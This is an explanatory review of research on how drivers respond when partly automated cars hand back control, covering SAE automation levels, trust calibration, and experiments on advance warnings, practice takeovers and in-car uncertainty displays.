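# Handover in automated driving: how people respond when the car warns of its own likely failures

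## What a handover is, and what it means to trust a car the right amount

In automated driving, a handover is the transfer of control from the car's driving system to the person in the driver's seat. Partly automated cars need handovers because they can drive only under some conditions, and a person has to take over when those conditions end or something breaks. Manufacturers can tell people beforehand where a system is likely to fail, in the manual, on a display during the drive or through a notice shortly before the handover. These warnings are meant to help drivers rely on the car where it works well and take over faster where it is likely to fail.

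SAE International (2016), the engineers' association behind the standard scale of driving automation, describes a typical handover. A car driving itself through a motorway traffic jam reaches a crash scene that its system cannot handle. The system prompts the driver to take over, and the driver steers around the wreck.

The numbers in this example are invented. The car is moving at 36 km/h, or 10 metres a second, when its sensors detect the stationary vehicles 80 metres ahead and a chime sounds. The chime is the takeover request, and it gives the driver a time budget of eight seconds before the car reaches the hazard. During the first second she looks up from her phone. Over the next two she finds the blocked lane, notices that traffic to her left is still moving and judges whether a gap will open. Psychologists call this situation awareness, which means perceiving what is on the road, understanding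 it and projecting what comes next. Four seconds after the chime she turns the wheel, so her takeover time is four seconds and 40 metres remain for the manoeuvre. Without the chime, she would still have been reading as those eight seconds passed, and researchers would instead speak of her reaction time, which they count from a visible event such as braking ahead.

### Who has to watch the road

SAE's scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive wherever a person could). A Level 2 system both steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, be ready to take control "with or without warning". At Level 3 the driver may look away and do something else, but must respond to the system's prompts. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) reports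 that the first Level 3 car to win official approval and go on sale was a Mercedes-Benz with Drive Pilot in 2022. A Level 4 vehicle can reach safety by itself within its limits. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless vehicle in a city centre has a failure, switches on its hazard lights, pulls over, parks and calls for help.

The boundaries between levels are less firm than the numbering suggests. SAE's 2021 revision allows for some automated fallback at Level 3 and some alerts to the people inside at Level 4, according to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, call the distinction between Levels 2 and 3 "highly tenuous", because someone who has stopped monitoring the road can hardly know how to respond to a sudden request. Kim (2024), in *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy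 Automated Vehicles*, observed people on the road in a car with several levels of automation and found them confused about which mode was on. In her online survey, no single view dominated about who performs which driving task after the driver has intervened.

The levels describe what the person is supposed to do, which may differ from what the person does. Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), a driver who stops watching the road is still responsible for watching it. A warning does not change the level either. The 2021 edition excludes systems that only inform or alert the driver from the scale because they do not alter the driver's role. A Level 2 car that sounded a chime before nearly every failure would still be Level 2, although its driver might soon treat it as Level 3.

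### What a car can announce

A system limit is a condition the designers did not build the system to handle, such as the end of the motorway or a work zone. The system can usually recognise a limit, sometimes well in advance with the help of a map. A malfunction is an unexpected error in conditions the system was built for, such as a sensor fault on a clear, dry motorway. If the system detects the fault, it can still warn the driver, but with little or no notice. In a silent failure, the system detects no problem and gives no warning, so only the driver can notice it.

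Under SAE's table of roles, reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a Level 3 system must check for both approaching limits and failures of its own. If it finds either, it must issue a timely request for the driver to take over, and disengage only after an appropriate time. The driver must still detect certain failures in the vehicle itself, as Ebinger and colleagues point out.

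At Level 2 the gaps are much wider. Carsten and Martens described production cars of their time in which the automatic steering could drop out without a sound, and the only sign was a small steering-wheel icon turning from green to grey. The system had registered the loss but displayed it badly, so this was not strictly a silent failure. They also described cars that displayed the lane markings as detected while driving out of the lane. Redesigning the icon would not help there, because the system had no information about the failure to display. They added that a car may take a bend well when a slower vehicle ahead holds its speed down, then fail in the same bend when the road is empty.

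A live warning can cover only the failures that the car predicts or detects. Information given before the drive can cover other failures too, but it can't alert the driver when one is about to happen. For example, a manual can state that the steering sometimes fails in tight curves, even though the car cannot predict which ones.

### Trust and reliance

Much of the research on how people respond to automated systems starts from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that drew on studies of aircraft, ships and process plants as well as cars. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, which in a car means leaving the system on and looking away from the road rather than monitoring closely or taking over.

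Trust and reliance need to be kept apart because other factors also affect whether a person relies on a system. In the sequence that Lee and See borrow from social psychology, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust feeds an intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Other attitudes also affect the intention, including perceived risk, workload and self-confidence. People who are sure of their own skill and doubt the machine tend to choose manual control, while people who are unsure of themselves lean towards the automation. Even after forming an intention, a person may not have time to act on it. A driver who has lost all trust in the car and decided to brake may still be too late.

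Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, argue that this account omits a belief that matters to drivers, that they can take back control when they want to. A driver who believes this may let a system they doubt keep running. To an observer, they look just like a driver who trusts the car completely.

People's behaviour towards automation can change even when their stated trust in it does not. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked people online to judge whether an image held more blue or more orange squares, then showed them an automated aid's advice and let them change their answer. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other. Among the 80 participants whose data the researchers kept, stated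 trust did not clearly change in either group, but willingness to switch to the aid's answer tended to rise in one group and fall in the other. The evidence is modest, because the difference between the groups was statistically clear but neither group's own trend was, and a colour task carries none of the risk of driving.

Carsten and Martens recount a 2016 study by Miller and colleagues in which many people said in a questionnaire that the car could handle a certain situation, but intervened when they met it in a driving simulator. Others had said the car could not handle it, but did nothing.

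### Calibrated trust

People can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See recall the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost their benefits. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust above that level, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust below it. Calibrated trust can be low. Carsten and Martens note that a driver who has little faith in a very unreliable system has judged it correctly.

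In a particular situation, calibration shows itself in how the person's action lines up with what the system would have done.

| | The system would cope | The system would fail |
|---|---|---|
| **The person relies on it** | Appropriate reliance | Overtrust: nobody corrects the failure |
| **The person intervenes** | Undertrust: the driver overrules a system that would have managed | Appropriate intervention |

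Carsten and Martens consider overtrust more dangerous than undertrust, and suggest that undertrust might even improve safety because a doubtful driver stays attentive. What counts as reliance also depends on the level of automation. At Level 2 a driver may leave the system on but may not look away, so looking away is misuse even when nothing goes wrong. At Level 3 the driver may glance at a phone.

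The table sorts drivers' actions, but an action doesn't necessarily show how much a driver trusts the car. A driver may take over because she likes driving or wants to learn how the car behaves. Lee and See describe operators who knowingly accepted worse performance for a while to learn about a system. Another practical obstacle is that once a driver on a real road has braked, nobody can observe what the car would have done.

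Counting correct cells alone can mislead. Suppose a system copes with 98 situations in 100. A driver who never intervenes will land in a correct cell 98 times without distinguishing one situation from another, and both of her errors will be the dangerous kind. Lee and See call what she lacks resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or to the conditions of the moment. A driver with high specificity might trust the car to keep its distance but not to steer through a work zone, and trust it less once heavy rain begins. Warnings about likely failures are meant to help drivers make these distinctions. A warning that lowered trust equally in all situations would only replace some overtrust with undertrust.

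### How expectations meet experience

People have expectations of an automated car before they use one. Walker and colleagues trace these expectations to personality, the media, what other people say and material such as the owner's manual. Together, the expectations form a mental model, a person's understanding of what the system does and when. A driver's trust at the start of the first drive is based on this model. The driver then relies on the car to some degree, watches what happens, revises the model and relies on the car a little more or less the next time.

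Walker and colleagues illustrate the cycle with an on-road study by Beggiato and colleagues. Fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance to the car ahead, read the relevant part of the manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Limitations that the manual described but the drivers never encountered on the road dropped out of their mental models. This is a serious problem for preparing drivers with advance information, because the failures that most need a warning are often rare.

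The loop can also reinforce a driver's initial trust or distrust. Lee and See point out that people who distrust a system do not switch it on, so they never see it work and their trust cannot grow. People who trust it highly watch it less and may miss the occasional fault that would have lowered their trust. So two drivers who begin with slightly different expectations can end up trusting the same system to very different degrees.

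Lee and See also report an attempt to put the process into mathematics, using operators of a simulated process plant. A first-order differential equation fitted the way trust changed over time. If T is present trust, T* the level that the system's current performance would justify, and τ (tau) a time constant, the simplest equation of this type is

dT/dt = (T* − T) / τ

Trust moves towards the justified level at a speed proportional to the remaining gap, and closes about 63 per cent of that gap in a time τ. A time-series model of this kind accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variance in how the operators relied on the automation. When a car drives into fog, T* falls at once but T falls slowly, so the driver trusts the car too much for a while. A good warning shortens this period by changing the driver's expectation before experience does. The equation is too simple in at least one respect,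 because in it trust falls and recovers at the same pace. Lee and See raise the possibility of hysteresis, meaning that the delay depends on the direction of the change.

Because learning depends on what the driver has seen, Walker and colleagues want researchers to measure experience by the number of distinct situations a driver has met, not by kilometres or hours. By that measure, driving 10,000 km in one lane of a quiet motorway counts as one situation.

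### How researchers measure trust

Researchers most often measure trust with a questionnaire of several items, which people fill in before or after a drive. It can cover different aspects of trust, and researchers can test it for consistency, but it gives an average over the whole drive and cannot show the half-minute in which trust collapsed. People filling in a form also have time to think and face no danger if they are wrong, which Carsten and Martens offer as one explanation of the mismatch that Miller and colleagues found.

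Some researchers track trust during a drive by repeatedly asking one short question. Ebinger and colleagues had 40 people in a Level 3 simulator rate their current trust in the system aloud from 1 to 7, eight times per drive. This method shows when trust changes but reduces it to a single number. Walker and colleagues advise using one-item ratings only where there is no alternative. Repeated questions may also remind people that the system deserves some suspicion.

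Researchers can estimate reliance without questioning drivers by using a camera to record how often they look at the road. Less looking suggests more reliance. In a 2012 simulator experiment by Carsten and others, which Carsten and Martens describe, people who had already used hands-off lane keeping chose to watch a video for 43 per cent of their motorway driving time once the car controlled both steering and speed. Gaze is still an imperfect guide to trust. Ebinger and colleagues list several studies in which monitoring correlated with stated trust and others in which it did not. In their own experiment, a temporary failure cut trust at once, and the ratings took time to recover. Monitoring rose when the failure began but fell as soon as it ended, so gaze data alone would not have shown that trust was still recovering. Looking at the road also does not guarantee that a driver is ready to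 take over, because her mind may be elsewhere and her hands in her lap.

Takeovers are the measure most directly related to safety, and they form the rows of the two-by-two table. But they are rare in a well-functioning car, so each participant contributes few of them, and researchers cannot tell from a takeover alone why the person acted. Researchers sometimes also measure bodily signals such as skin conductance, which changes with arousal whatever the cause.

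None of these instruments measures calibration directly, since calibration is a relation between trust and capability. Researchers disagree about whether that relation can be measured. Lee and See draw it as a graph, with capability on one axis, trust on the other and good calibration along the diagonal, which implies that the two can share a scale. Walker and colleagues answer that in driving research, people in practice assess calibration rather than measure it, and that assessment gives more insight into how, why and when drivers use automation. In one of their examples, a driver expects a request to take control and gets ready for it. An observer can see that she is well calibrated without computing anything.

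Walker and colleagues are right about trust as an attitude, because a trust rating of 5 on a seven-point scale and 95 per cent reliability have no common unit. Their case is weaker for behaviour. When an experimenter decides in advance which situations the system will fail in, counting how often drivers rely on it or intervene in each situation is an objective measurement, and much of the useful evidence on warnings comes from such counts. The assessment also depends on who makes it, and consistency between evaluators is one of the standards Walker and colleagues set for a good measure. The dispute matters less in practice on public roads, where nobody knows the car's true capability from one second to the next.

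### What driving simulators leave out

Most handover experiments take place in simulators, because it would be unethical to let a real car drift towards traffic to test whether the driver notices. The main thing simulators lack is danger, so researchers try to put something else at stake. Ebinger and colleagues told participants that half of their pay depended on how well they drove in the high-risk condition, which also had heavy rain, poor visibility and slight swerves towards the lane marking. Everyone received the full sum afterwards. Under high risk, participants reported lower trust, watched the road more and took over more often. So people in a simulator respond to risk, but losing part of a fee is much less serious than injury, and the effect of the money can't be separated from the effects of the rain and the swerves.

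Those drives also lasted only about 15 minutes each, too short to show the effects of long exposure. Beggiato's drivers needed five trips before their trust levelled off, and owners use such systems for years, mostly without incident. Failures are also frequent in experiments, and participants probably expect something to happen. Lee and See address a version of this objection. Early laboratory work had shown that people with other tasks to do miss failures of highly reliable automation, but critics could blame inexperienced participants or an unrealistic number of faults. Researchers repeated the work with experienced pilots, and again with infrequent faults, and found the same pattern.

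These gaps probably bias the results in opposite directions. Without real danger, people may let the car carry on when they would have braked on a real road. In a short session full of events, they may also stay more alert than they would on a daily commute. No simple correction can convert times measured in a simulator into times on a motorway. Comparing two groups who faced the same event with different warnings is more reliable, because both groups drove under the same artificial conditions.

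## Telling drivers before they set off what the system may get wrong

People tend to expect a new automated system to work almost perfectly, and a failure damages their trust partly because it contradicts that expectation. In *Role of System Status Information in the Development of Trust*, Manser, Campbell and colleagues apply this idea to cars, saying that trust can fall when a car does not behave as its driver expects. If so, a failure should damage trust less when the driver knew about the weakness beforehand. Knowing about it should also tell the driver when to pay attention. For example, someone who has heard that a car has trouble following faded lane markings can look up from her phone at the start of a work zone.

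These two predictions need separate evidence, because a driver's feelings about the car after a failure may reveal little about whether she was watching the road before it. *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) gives some support to the prediction about feelings, citing evidence that knowing a system's limitations in advance can reduce the effect of failures on trust. Warnings are only part of what people know about a car before driving it. *Two Routes to Trust Calibration*, by Kraus, Forster and colleagues, describes an online experiment with 519 people that varied both the stated reliability of a Level 3 system and the reputation of its brand.

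### A malfunction that people knew might come

In two driving-simulator experiments published in 2019, researchers in Germany tested the prediction about trust. The simulated car drove itself along a motorway at Level 3 and overtook slower vehicles. After each overtaking manoeuvre, the researchers paused the drive and participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 on a short questionnaire.

The first experiment had 31 participants with an average age of 24. While the car drove, they played Tetris on a tablet in the hope of winning a prize, but an accident or traffic violation would reset their score to zero. All of them received a takeover request early in the drive. About halfway through, the car malfunctioned for 16 of them. It gave a visual and an audible signal, switched on its indicator, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road, which the researchers called the safe mode. For the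 other 15, it overtook another vehicle instead.

Trust dipped after the takeover request and then recovered, a pattern that accounted for about 16 per cent of the relevant variation in the ratings (partial eta squared = 0.16). The malfunction produced a clearer dip. Average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then rose to 5.74 after the next overtaking manoeuvre (partial eta squared = 0.51). Participants whose car kept working showed no reliable change in trust over the same period.

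The second experiment tested the effect of a warning. Its 47 participants received no takeover requests and were split into four groups, each combining a malfunction or a faultless drive with full or minimal information. Participants with full information learned that reflections and glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and trigger the safe mode. The researchers also explained the safe mode in detail and let them experience a malfunction during practice. Participants with minimal information heard only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned, and they did not experience a malfunction during practice.

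| Group | People | Trust before the malfunction | Trust just after | Trust one manoeuvre later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction, full information | 12 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |
| Malfunction, minimal information | 11 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| No malfunction, full information | 11 | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 |
| No malfunction, minimal information | 13 | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 |

For participants whose car did not malfunction, the table gives ratings from the same points in the drive. Among those who had a malfunction, participants with minimal information lost almost half a point of trust and then regained it, and this pattern was statistically significant (partial eta squared = 0.36). Those with full information lost less than a tenth of a point, with no significant trend. Participants who received the warning had taken it in. They scored 3.82 on a set of questions about whether they had expected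 a malfunction, compared with 2.39 for the others.

This result is uncertain because each group had only 11 or 12 people, so a few individuals could change an average a lot. The researchers also analysed each group's curve separately, and finding a significant dip in one group but not in another does not show that the size of the dip differs between them.

It is also unclear which part of the preparation worked, because participants with full information received an explanation of the causes, an account of the safe mode and a practice malfunction together. In the first experiment, everyone had practised the same kind of malfunction without hearing why it happened, and trust still fell when it happened again. Practice alone was therefore probably not enough, although the experiments involved different people playing different games.

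### Was trust calibrated, or protected from the evidence?

If people's trust stays flat after a failure, the warning may have already brought it to the right level, so the failure left nothing to correct. People may instead have used the warning to explain the failure away. In that case their trust was still at the wrong level, and the warning had made them slower to learn from what the car did.

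The warning did not measurably lower drivers' trust before the malfunction. This fits poorly with the idea that the warning calibrated trust, because information about sensor failures should lower trust that was too high. The groups with full and minimal information both began with trust ratings of about 4.85. After practice, but before the main drive, their ratings were 5.19 and 5.33, a difference well within chance.

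Drivers may also have had no reason to trust the car less, because the malfunction was harmless and the car did what the researchers had said it would. A driver who sees the car pull over safely after its sensors fail learns both that the sensors can fail and that the safe mode works, and a general trust rating combines the two.

Only drivers' behaviour could settle the matter, and the researchers did not measure it. The most useful measure would be where drivers looked as the car approached a white-sided lorry. Drivers with calibrated trust should look up near these lorries more often than unwarned drivers, and carry on with their game the rest of the time. If the warning had only given drivers an excuse for the car's mistakes, they would look up no more often than unwarned drivers. If it had made them generally nervous, they would look up constantly throughout the drive.

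A second test would use a failure that the warning had not covered, preferably one that required the driver to act. After a few such failures, drivers with calibrated trust should rely on the car less, while those who had learned to excuse malfunctions would rely on it as much as before and might take over too late.

### Explaining why the system fails

Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge*, recorded trust and behaviour. Participants rode in the front passenger seat of a simulated Level 4 car and held an emergency-stop button. The car made two runs around a university campus, each lasting about ten minutes. Each full run contained five hazards, including a pedestrian who stepped out suddenly and traffic lights that the car missed in fog or rain. A weak version of the car could handle one of the five hazards, and a capable version four. Participants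 earned a point for each second of automated driving and 200 points for each necessary stop. They lost 200 points for an unnecessary stop and 10,000 for a crash, which also ended the run.

Before the second run, Khastgir and colleagues read out a script about the car's limitations. It explained that the supplier had saved money by fitting a low-grade camera, that such cameras recognise objects less well in rain, snow and fog, and that the car might not know who has priority at a roundabout or a zebra crossing. The researchers deliberately gave reasons as well as rules, an approach they call informed safety. A driver who understands that the camera needs a clear image can work out that low sun may be a problem too, rather than learning only that the car does not work in fog. No group heard only the rules, so the experiment cannot show whether the reasons made a difference.

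Among the 21 people who rode in the weak car, average trust rose from 32.4 to 65.4 on a scale of 0 to 100 after they heard about its faults. Among the 12 in the capable car, it rose from 54.2 to 70.5. Khastgir and colleagues interpret this as better calibration. They draw on Lee and See's idea of "good failures", which people can predict and prepare for, so they do little damage to trust.

The trust ratings are hard to reconcile with the usual meaning of calibration, because people trusted the two cars almost equally after the explanation even though one coped with four times as many hazards as the other. The wording of the question may explain this. The researchers told participants that trusting the system meant trusting it to do what it was supposed to do "as advertised to you". A poor car with an honest description can score well on that question, because it does what the description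 promises. The ratings may therefore reflect how far people believed the description much more than how capable they thought the car was.

People in the weak car said they trusted it twice as much, but they also stopped it more often. All 21 had an accident in the first run, compared with eight in the second (an average of 0.38 accidents per person). Unnecessary stops rose from 0.48 to 2.67 per person. People had not used the explanation to excuse the car's failures, but they still could not reliably tell which situations it could handle. In the capable car, accidents and unnecessary stops both fell slightly, but neither change was statistically significant.

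The design exaggerates the rise in unnecessary stops. A crash ended the run, so everyone in the weak car had a shortened first run and less time to press the button unnecessarily. Most of them completed the second run, which gave them many more opportunities to do so.

Experience may also explain the fall in accidents. The script always came between the two runs, and by the second run people had already met hazards of the same kinds and crashed. A control group of 15 people rode in both versions of the car without hearing any explanation, and their trust did not change significantly between runs. But Khastgir and colleagues give no accident figures for this group, so the effect of the script cannot be separated from that of experience.

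Most of the remaining accidents happened because people pressed the button too late. The explanation had described the dangerous kinds of situation, but they still had to recognise each one as it developed. Several complained that the car gave no warnings during the drive, and Khastgir and colleagues concluded that drivers need live information about the system's state as well as advance knowledge.

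### Introductions that promote or lower trust

Manufacturers and the media are more likely to praise a car than to describe its faults. *Impacts of In-vehicle Alert Systems on Situational Awareness and Driving Performance* (Souders, Agrawal and Peeta, 2022) describes a 2016 online experiment by Nees in which people read a short account of a self-driving car. Those who read an idealised version, in which the automation was perfect, were more willing to accept such cars than a control group or those who read a realistic version, in which the driver had to monitor the car and sometimes intervene. This shows that a description can shift attitudes, at least among people who have not yet driven the car.

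In a driving simulator study, Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) used a video, a written description and a practice drive to promote trust in one group and lower it in another. Souders and colleagues report that people in the trust-promoted group were more likely to spend less time watching the road and more time on another task. They were also more likely to make risky takeover manoeuvres, and to crash in a situation where they had to take over.

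A warning should have these effects on behaviour, but the groups had also practised different takeovers. The trust-promoted group practised on an empty road, while the trust-lowered group practised a critical takeover similar to the one everyone later faced. That practice could have improved the trust-lowered group's response to the later event even if the video and text had no effect. It could also have taught them that takeover requests tend to come in dangerous situations, giving them good reason to watch the road more closely.

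Souders and colleagues removed this difference in an experiment funded by the US Department of Transportation. Both groups watched largely the same video, which explained the SAE levels, how to operate a simulated Level 3 system, and what the system could and could not do. One group's version ended with a reminder to keep paying attention to hazards and be ready to take over. The other's ended with a list of safety and convenience benefits that Levels 4 and 5 might bring, which the researchers intended to inflate people's opinion of the Level 3 car. Both groups then practised the same non-critical takeover, and neither the participants nor the experimenters running the sessions knew who was in which group.

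Participants then made three motorway drives while copying numbers on a tablet. In the first drive, the car changed lanes late and passed a slower vehicle closely. In the second, a bus hid a broken-down vehicle and the participant had to take over. In the third, the car braked late for slower traffic. A single chime signalled the system's uncertainty, and in the second drive a takeover request followed.

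There were few differences between the groups in how they monitored the road or took over. People who had seen the future benefits rated themselves as more familiar with the technology over the course of the experiment, though their ratings remained low. A reminder at the end of a video therefore seems to have little effect on behaviour. The result is weaker evidence about the effect of explaining the limitations themselves, because both groups had already heard them. The chimes may also have hidden any difference in vigilance, since they alerted everyone just before each event.

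Together, the two experiments suggest that practice explains at least part of what Körber and colleagues observed. The descriptions may still have had an effect, because Körber and colleagues tried to create a much larger difference in trust than changing the ending of a video could.

### Reading a description or practising a takeover

Written information alone has not worked well. Souders and colleagues describe a 2019 video-based simulator experiment by Boelhouwer and others in which some participants received written information about the automated system, similar to a user's manual. It did not make them better at recognising when they needed to resume control or meaningfully change their mental models. People are unlikely to drive differently if reading about the car doesn't change how they understand it.

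Souders and colleagues also found that hands-on experience mattered for some aspects of takeover performance, although the ending of the video made little difference. A driver can learn from a description that she will have to look up, find the hazard and take the wheel, but practice lets her work out the movements before she has to make them under time pressure.

Hergeth, Lorenz and Krems (2017) tested this contrast by comparing drivers who had no introduction to takeover requests with drivers who had been given a description of one or had experienced one. According to their paper's title, prior familiarisation affects both takeover performance and trust. Most takeover experiments include a practice request before the main drive, so they measure how people respond to something they have already done. They could therefore overestimate how well a new owner will cope, since her first request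 may come on a real motorway.

Khastgir and colleagues note that their finding on trust differs from that of Hergeth and colleagues, and suggest that this is because the earlier experiment told people about the system's boundaries without explaining how the system worked. That may be so, but the experiments differed in many other ways. For example, one studied drivers who had to take control of a car, while the other studied passengers with a stop button.

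Practice is a limited form of warning because it prepares drivers for the situations it includes, and a manufacturer cannot stage every possible failure. A driver who has practised taking over at a blocked lane may still be surprised when the car drifts in a bend. The practice in Körber's trust-lowered condition closely matched the later test, which is the most favourable case for practice.

The information also has to be accurate. An unlisted problem may surprise the driver, and a listed problem that the car does not have may lead her to intervene unnecessarily. Beggiato and Krems (2013) tested correct, incomplete and incorrect descriptions of adaptive cruise control. Khastgir and colleagues cite this study as evidence that a driver who starts with inaccurate information needs extra mental effort to correct it as she uses the system. Accuracy is hard to achieve because the manufacturer must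 first find the failures through testing, and software updates can change which ones remain.

### First impressions and later choices

A demonstration can shape expectations more strongly than a description. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021), 42 university students watched videos of an automated car in situations where someone might have to take over. Half began with ten videos in which the car always succeeded, and half with ten in which it always failed. Everyone then watched 20 more videos, in which the car failed one, four or six times depending on the session (95, 80 or 70 per cent accuracy). Each participant completed all three sessions, two days apart.

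The opening videos had a large but short-lived effect on stated trust. After ten failures, average trust was between 1.6 and 1.8 on a seven-point scale, but one video later it had risen to between 3.3 and 3.9. After ten successes it was above 5, and at the two lower accuracy levels it fell to about 4.4 after one more video. Across all 20 test videos, trust followed the car's accuracy, and the opening videos had no significant overall effect.

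People's choices showed the opposite pattern. Each video paused before the outcome, and participants said whether they would take over. Ayoub and colleagues then calculated an agreement fraction:

A = (choices that matched the outcome) / (all choices)

A choice matched the outcome if the participant left the car alone when it would cope, or took over when it would fail. Participants who started with successes scored significantly higher than those who started with failures, while the car's accuracy made no significant difference. Ayoub and colleagues take this as a sign that first impressions kept influencing reliance after people had adjusted their stated trust.

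The measure makes that conclusion less certain. Someone who never took over would score 0.95 with the best car and 0.70 with the worst without judging any situation. Participants who had started with successes may have scored higher only because they intervened less and the car usually drove correctly without them. That would still be a lasting effect on behaviour, and it would mean that ten early failures had made people intervene when there was no need.

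The experiment was also very different from driving. Participants watched videos on a computer and could not be hurt. All of the failures but only three of the successes happened in bad weather, so participants could use fog or snow to guess what would come next. The opening videos were also extreme, since no manufacturer would introduce a car by showing it fail ten times in a row. Still, the experiment gives a reason not to rely on trust ratings alone. The introduction stopped affecting those ratings almost at once, but participants' choices suggested that it still influenced what they did.

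### Whether to speak of success or failure

Safety information can describe the same car as succeeding 75 times in 100 or failing 25 times in 100. Psychologists have often found that people react more strongly to the version that mentions losses. If this held for automated cars, manufacturers could make drivers more cautious by changing a few words.

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, found no sign of such an effect. Each of their 30 participants completed 16 short simulated drives through fog to a junction, where a pedestrian might be about to cross. The system reported what it had detected and suggested braking or going straight on, and participants had seven seconds to choose. The system's suggestions were correct 100, 75 or 50 per cent of the time, with ten people assigned to each level.

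Before each drive, a message about the system appeared for five seconds. At the middle level of reliability, the positive version described "a relatively high chance of driving task success", and the negative version described a relatively low chance of failure. Each participant saw both versions on different drives. The wording did not significantly affect trust, how reliable people thought the system was, whether they followed its suggestions or how fast they responded. Average trust was slightly higher after the negative messages (3.56 out of 5) than after the positive ones (3.47), the opposite of what was expected.

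Actual reliability had a large effect. Average trust was 4.05 for the most reliable system, 3.40 for the middle one and 3.09 for the least reliable. People followed the most reliable system's suggestions every time, the middle system's 76 per cent of the time and the least reliable system's 52 per cent. These figures almost match the proportion of suggestions that were correct. Participants could see the junction for themselves and made the right choice in 98 per cent of drives, so they were probably checking each suggestion and rejecting the bad ones. They relied on the systems appropriately, but to do so they had to look at the road at the right moment, which the task prompted them to do.

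People using the best system also reported the lowest situation awareness. One of them said that by the last few drives she had almost stopped looking at the surroundings and simply followed the suggestions. Reading that the system was almost certain to succeed may have encouraged this, but Li and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the message from that of experience, because everyone who used the best system both read that it was highly reliable and found it to be so.

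The experiment therefore shows that one wording worked about as well as the other, but not whether either was better than no message. The messages also didn't specify where or why the system might fail, so a driver who read that failure was relatively unlikely had no more reason to look up at one junction than at the next. The lack of a framing effect is consistent with the weak effect of the reminder that Souders and colleagues tested, which also gave people nothing specific to look for.

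### How long advance information lasts

In the German experiment with the safe mode, the warning prevented a dip in trust that would have disappeared anyway after another overtaking manoeuvre or two. By the end of the drive, trust stood at 5.90 among people who had received full information before their malfunction and 5.96 among those who had received little. The warning therefore matters mainly for drivers who would otherwise have switched the system off during the dip and never used it again.

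Most of the other experiments took place in a single visit. Khastgir's participants heard the explanation minutes before they met the hazards, and Li's saw a new message before every drive. Ayoub's participants came back for three sessions, but they watched a new set of videos at the start of each one. None of these experiments can show whether an owner remembers a limitation months after hearing about it at the dealership.

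Evidence from real roads suggests that experience soon outweighs people's prior beliefs. Walker (2018) measured trust in Level 2 cars before people drove them, immediately afterwards and two weeks later, and found that trust changed substantially after the drive. Beggiato's cruise-control drivers, too, forgot limitations within two months if they had read about them but never encountered them.

General information given before a drive can raise drivers' stated trust or prevent a temporary fall in it. The evidence that it changes behaviour is weaker. The clearest improvements came when drivers had also practised a similar takeover or had already met the hazards. Reminders and changes of wording had little or no effect. A specific explanation of what the car cannot do may well help, and Khastgir's accident figures are encouraging, but nobody has yet shown that it makes drivers watch the right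 parts of the road a few weeks later.

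## Showing the car's uncertainty while it drives

Several of Khastgir's participants wanted the car to warn them during the drive as well. Designers have tried to meet that need with an uncertainty display, a live in-car signal of the system's confidence that it can cope. Kunze (2019) argues in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, that nobody can expect drivers to memorise a system's limits, because even the developers may not know them all.

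For such a display to work, the car has to estimate its chance of failing, convert the estimate into a level, and show that level in a way the driver notices and understands. The driver then has to act on it, for example by looking up sooner. Most experiments have tested how drivers respond to the display, and few have tested whether a car could produce the right signal.

### How a car can estimate its chance of failing

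The quality of the sensor readings is one source of information about the car's uncertainty. Lidar, which measures distances with laser light, tends to be less accurate in rain, and manufacturers warn that some sensors are less reliable in tunnels, according to Krüger, Driessen and colleagues (2020) in *Feeling Uncertain*. They suggest that a system could estimate its uncertainty from the variance of a signal or from disagreement between sensors. If the measured distance to a steadily moving lorry jumps about, each reading is less trustworthy. If the camera puts the lorry 60 metres ahead and the radar puts it at 48, at least one is wrong, even if the car cannot determine which.

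Developers can apply the same idea to software by running several models on the same scene and treating disagreement between their outputs as a sign of uncertainty. The method fails when all the sensors or models make the same mistake, because the car then registers little uncertainty and fails without warning.

A car can also use what its makers already know about difficult conditions. Faltaous, Baumann and colleagues (2018), in *Design Guidelines for Reliability Communication in Autonomous Vehicles*, mention the accident statistics of a road as a possible input. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, propose a calculation for bends, where automatic steering may give up if the sideways acceleration is too high. A car with a map knows the radius r of the next bend and its own speed v, so it can work out the sideways acceleration in advance:

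a = v² / r

Suppose the automated steering stops working above a lateral acceleration of 2.5 m/s² and the bend has a radius of 230 metres (both figures are invented). At 90 km/h the acceleration would be 2.7 m/s², so the car can predict that it will fail to steer through the bend. At 85 km/h it would be 2.4 m/s², which is below the limit, so the car can advise the driver to slow down.

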